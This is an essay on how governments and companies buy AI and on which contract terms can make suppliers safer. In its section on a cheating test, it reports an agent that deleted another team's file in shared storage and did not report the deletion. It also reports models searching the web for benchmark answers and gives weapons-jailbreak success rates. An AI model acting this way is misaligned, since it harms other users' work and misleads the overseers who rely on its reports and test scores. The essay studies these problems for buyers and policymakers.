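*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves. For a large purchase, a city usually publishes its requirements, scores the bids and negotiates a contract, so it has several chances to ask about safety.

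Employees did not always know what to ask. When one team bought a chatbot, the risk that it would make things up was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Vendors often gave basic information about their systems only when asked. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system, and three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to once problems appeared. One city discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

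Many purchases skipped these steps. Employees could buy cheap tools with a city purchasing card, use free ones or accept donations. Suppose a city reviews only purchases above $10,000. If 200 employees each buy a $20-a-month subscription, the city spends $48,000 a year on AI and reviews none of it. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to its maker. Johnson and colleagues also cite Palantir, which gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". A city can also "piggyback" on another government's existing contract, often without negotiating its own terms.

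Price is a poor guide to risk, since a free tool can read the same confidential files as an expensive one. Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review that could also cover free tools. One built the review into the online system it already used for purchases. Another city sent even donated software through its central purchasing office.

Cities have also begun to share contract terms. The GovAI Coalition, which San José leads, had more than 150 local, county and state agencies as members by March 2024. It published a form on which vendors describe their training data, tests and error rates, and a set of standard clauses that make the answers binding. California's governor had already ordered state agencies to reform how they buy AI. The EU has voluntary model clauses for public buyers, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

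Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the coalition items that mattered most to them. That may suit each city, but a vendor could face a different list from every customer, as suppliers did with electronic ordering. The clauses also don't help when a city accepts the vendor's own terms for a cheap tool.

The researchers found the cities they studied through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. They did not interview vendors. Their study is good evidence of how AI gets past a review, but it can't show how often that happens or whether the new clauses have made any system safer.

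### How small most buyers are

A clause is only useful if the supplier accepts it. Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $67.8 billion a year at that rate. The table compares this with what some customers might spend.

| Customer | Yearly spending | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
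|---|---|---|
| A small agency | $100,000 | 0.00015% |
| A large city or mid-sized company | $1 million | 0.0015% |
| A very large company | $10 million | 0.015% |
| The Pentagon, under its 2025 agreement | At most $100 million | 0.15% |
| The whole federal government, if it spent its 2022 AI budget on Claude | $3.3 billion | 4.9% |

Almost no customer is a dominant buyer of Claude. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, but only about 250 had spent more than $10 million. A customer would have to spend $6.8 billion a year to account for 10% of Anthropic's revenue.

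Two unnamed customers were exceptions in 2025. Each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million, according to a Reuters story cited by 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. Some investors guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both tools also offer competitors' models, so if the guess is right, these customers could move their users elsewhere fairly easily. But Anthropic has grown so fast that $550 million would be less than 1% of its revenue at the 2026 rate.

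Customers have more power as a group. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of the company's contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, so it would struggle if many customers left at once. It has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. A buyer that accepts one gives up some of its power to leave, so it would do well to ask for the safety terms it wants before signing.

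A government can also harm a supplier out of proportion to what it spends. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that governments' actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The Pentagon did this kind of harm by threatening Anthropic's sales to other companies, a threat that a city cannot make.

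A single buyer can have more influence over small firms that build products on these models. A company that sells chatbots to local governments might get 20% of its sales from one city, so it would have good reason to agree if the city asked for better records and prompt reports of mistakes.

But the city may also want to know what data the underlying model learned from. The chatbot company, like the contractors covered by GSA's March draft, is too small a customer to make the model developer disclose this, so the city's demand may stop with the chatbot company. Carmakers' demands for electronic ordering often stopped at tier-one suppliers too, though that was because the next firms down saw little benefit.

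### What a buyer can check

A supplier that accepts a term may still ignore it, so the term should produce something the buyer can check.

| Contract term | What the buyer can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a log of the AI's actions | Whether the log matches the buyer's own records | Why the model acted as it did |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | When the report of a known incident arrived | Incidents that the supplier missed or concealed |
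| Give notice before changing the model | Whether the answers to a fixed set of questions suddenly change | Changes that those questions don't detect |
| Reach a certain score on a test | The score, if the buyer or an independent tester repeats the test | Behaviour in situations the test leaves out |
| Manage bias effectively | Very little, unless the contract defines a measure and a limit | Most of what matters |

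The last row closely resembles a GovAI Coalition clause that requires vendors to demonstrate that they manage bias effectively. A vendor could meet that requirement with a well-written document. It would be harder to satisfy a clause that limits how many serious errors a translation system may make in 1,000 sentences chosen by the buyer.

Suppliers may resist disclosing even simple numbers. Polsky and Doty describe a translation software vendor that refused to tell an agency how accurate its product was, because it considered the figure proprietary. The agency, which was comparing bids, could have excluded any bidder that wouldn't disclose its accuracy, or tested all the products itself on the same documents. Testing them itself is better, because a vendor can choose easy texts for its own test.

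### Putting a cheating score in a contract

Buyers of AI agents could also cite an outside test. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

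The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These differences are large enough to influence a purchase. A buyer could, for instance, require by contract that the supplier's agent cheat in fewer than 5% of the test's runs.

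That limit would be less precise than it looks. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be above the limit even though its score is below. The score is also an average, so it doesn't show which scenarios a model cheats in. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembles that one scenario should avoid the first model. Buyers therefore need the results for each kind of task, which Gray Swan also publishes.

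The contract would also need to define cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it takes an unintended shortcut to the goal and falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. The definition doesn't require proof that the model meant to deceive anyone. That is sensible for a contract, since a buyer can find out which file an agent deleted much more easily than what the agent intended.

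Once sales depend on a score, suppliers have a reason to train for it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but a developer can read the published descriptions, write hundreds of similar scenarios and train its model on them. Some of this training could help, because a model that learns not to delete other people's files in practice scenarios may also leave them alone at work. But the model might learn only to recognize the kind of situation that appears in tests. A supplier could also submit a carefully configured version of its agent and sell customers a cheaper one.

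I've seen no evidence that anyone has done this to Gray Swan's test, but other tests have had related problems.

 

According to NIST, the testing company Scale AI caught models searching the internet for answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. A buyer that had set a minimum score would have paid for ability the models didn't have.

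Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest. It pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy, but sells private evaluations to AI developers. A developer that buys one could learn how to do better on the public test. There is a similar worry when clothing factories and defence contractors pay their own assessors.

A single score can also distract buyers from other dangers. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's at avoiding cheating, but Faisal reports that they were among the best at resisting attackers' hidden instructions. A buyer whose agent reads emails from strangers might reasonably care more about that resistance. Buyers would probably be safest using public scores to make a shortlist, then testing the finished product on their own tasks and repeating the tests after every major update.

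### Safety for people outside the contract

Even a buyer that can check everything may not want to pay for safety. Suppose a safer agent costs a company $50,000 more a year but saves it $20,000 in expected losses and saves other people $100,000. The total savings exceed the extra cost, but the company will choose the cheaper agent unless it expects to pay for at least $30,000 of the harm to others. Clothing brands had a similar reason to neglect fire doors in their suppliers' factories.

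Public buyers should do better, because voters can punish a city whose software mistreats them. But the people most at risk may have little influence, or may never learn that software played a part in a decision. One city employee told Johnson and colleagues about negotiating whether a vendor would cover the city if someone sued the city for bias. Such a clause gives the vendor a reason to be careful only if the person harmed can find out what happened and afford to sue.

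The problem is worst for catastrophic misuse. Gray Swan also tests how well models refuse to help with chemical and biological weapons. In the chemical test, an attacker has a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra in a single attempt, and a 5.7% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. A supermarket that buys a chatbot gains almost nothing from the difference, since its staff aren't trying to make weapons. Stricter safeguards may even make the chatbot less useful to the supermarket, if they sometimes block harmless questions about cleaning products.

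The supermarket's contract also wouldn't stop an attacker who uses a different account. It would help only if the developer gave every customer the same safeguards. Polsky and Doty expect something like this, because they think technology companies can't sell different products to different jurisdictions. That is plausible for the basic model, which is expensive to train, but less plausible for the filters and rules around it. Anthropic, for example, had already given the Pentagon looser terms than its ordinary customers.

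### When the government changes

Governments can introduce purchasing rules quickly, and a new administration can remove them just as quickly. While Johnson and colleagues were conducting interviews, the White House issued requirements for federal agencies' use of AI, and the next administration revoked them. The federal form on which software makers vouched for their own security lasted less than two years. The Pentagon suspended its outside cybersecurity checks shortly before most were due to begin.

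Before suppliers invest in meeting a safety requirement, they consider how long it is likely to last. Suppose a company could build a testing system for $300,000 and win government work worth $120,000 a year in profit for as long as the requirement lasts. If there is a 30% chance each year that the government drops it, the requirement's expected life is about 3.3 years and the expected profit is $400,000, so the company should build the system. If the chance is 50%, the expected life is two years and the expected profit is $240,000, so the company should wait. Governments that often change their rules will therefore get less safety from each new rule.

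Terms in a signed contract can outlast the policy behind them, but only until the contract ends, and new officials may not enforce them. Terms adopted by cities have some protection, because a president can't cancel a clause that 150 agencies have adopted separately. Buyers can also use contract terms to loosen limits on AI use. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" demand relied on the same freedom to choose suppliers that a safety requirement would.

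### Deadlines and price cuts

Buyers may also make AI less safe by pushing suppliers to adopt it before they can supervise it. A customer that has read about AI's savings may demand a lower price or faster work, and the supplier may be able to meet that demand only by letting AI do tasks that nobody checks.

Suppose a company needs 12 weeks to test an AI system that will handle insurance claims, but its client wants it running in six. Each week of delay costs the company $10,000 in penalties, or $60,000 in all. The remaining tests would catch faults that would cost the company $40,000 and claimants $200,000. Skipping the tests saves the company $20,000 but leaves everyone together $180,000 worse off.

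Each part of this argument has some support. KPMG made its auditor charge less because of AI, and Amazon's drivers describe delivery targets that conflict with safe work. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that until December 2018, US government purchasing rules generally favoured the lowest qualified bidder, even for information technology. It warns that buying the cheapest AI could be dangerous. Cost was also central to many of the decisions Johnson and colleagues heard about.

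None of this evidence shows that a customer's deadline or price cut has led a supplier to use AI without proper supervision, though that is plausible. Suppliers have their own reasons to adopt AI quickly, so it would be hard to tell how much of the hurry customers caused. The best test would compare similar suppliers with tight and loose deadlines, measuring how much of the AI's work they checked and how many errors they missed.

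There is better evidence that buyers adopt AI carelessly themselves. The city that never discussed its chatbot's false answers was under no pressure from a larger customer. Federal agencies can use AI to help judge bids, and no federal acquisition rule governs that use, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). An agency should be able to show that it supervises its own AI if it wants its suppliers to supervise theirs.

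### Buying together, sharing tests and changing the law

Small buyers can get more from a large developer if they all ask for the same safety term. Suppose the term would cost the developer $1 million a year, and the developer earns 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. An agency that spends $200,000 a year brings in only $100,000 of profit, so the developer should refuse if that agency asks alone. If 150 such agencies make the same demand, $15 million of annual profit is at stake, and the developer should agree if it sees at least a 7% chance that they will all leave if it refuses.

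Those agencies would still provide only 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue. A group this small could win a cheap concession, but not one that cost Anthropic $20 million a year. The agencies must also want the same term and be prepared to carry out their threat not to buy. The GovAI Coalition's members weaken their position when each picks different clauses. Clothing brands partly solved the same problem after Rana Plaza by signing a binding contract, but the coalition's templates aren't binding. Competing private companies would have to make sure that a joint refusal to buy was legal.

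Sharing assessments would save agencies and vendors money. If the 150 agencies each paid $10,000 a year, they would have $1.5 million for testers who worked for them rather than for the vendors. A small city would get results it could not afford alone, and a vendor could answer one set of questions instead of 150. But the agencies could then all miss the same problems, so each should still test the system on some of its own cases.

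Neither remedy helps outsiders much. A law that made companies pay for the damage their AI causes would help them more, because the buyer in the earlier example would then choose the safer agent out of self-interest. Laws could also set minimum safeguards against weapons misuse for every customer, and require vendors to disclose basic facts such as error rates, so that a city could find out how accurate a translation tool was without having to negotiate for that information.
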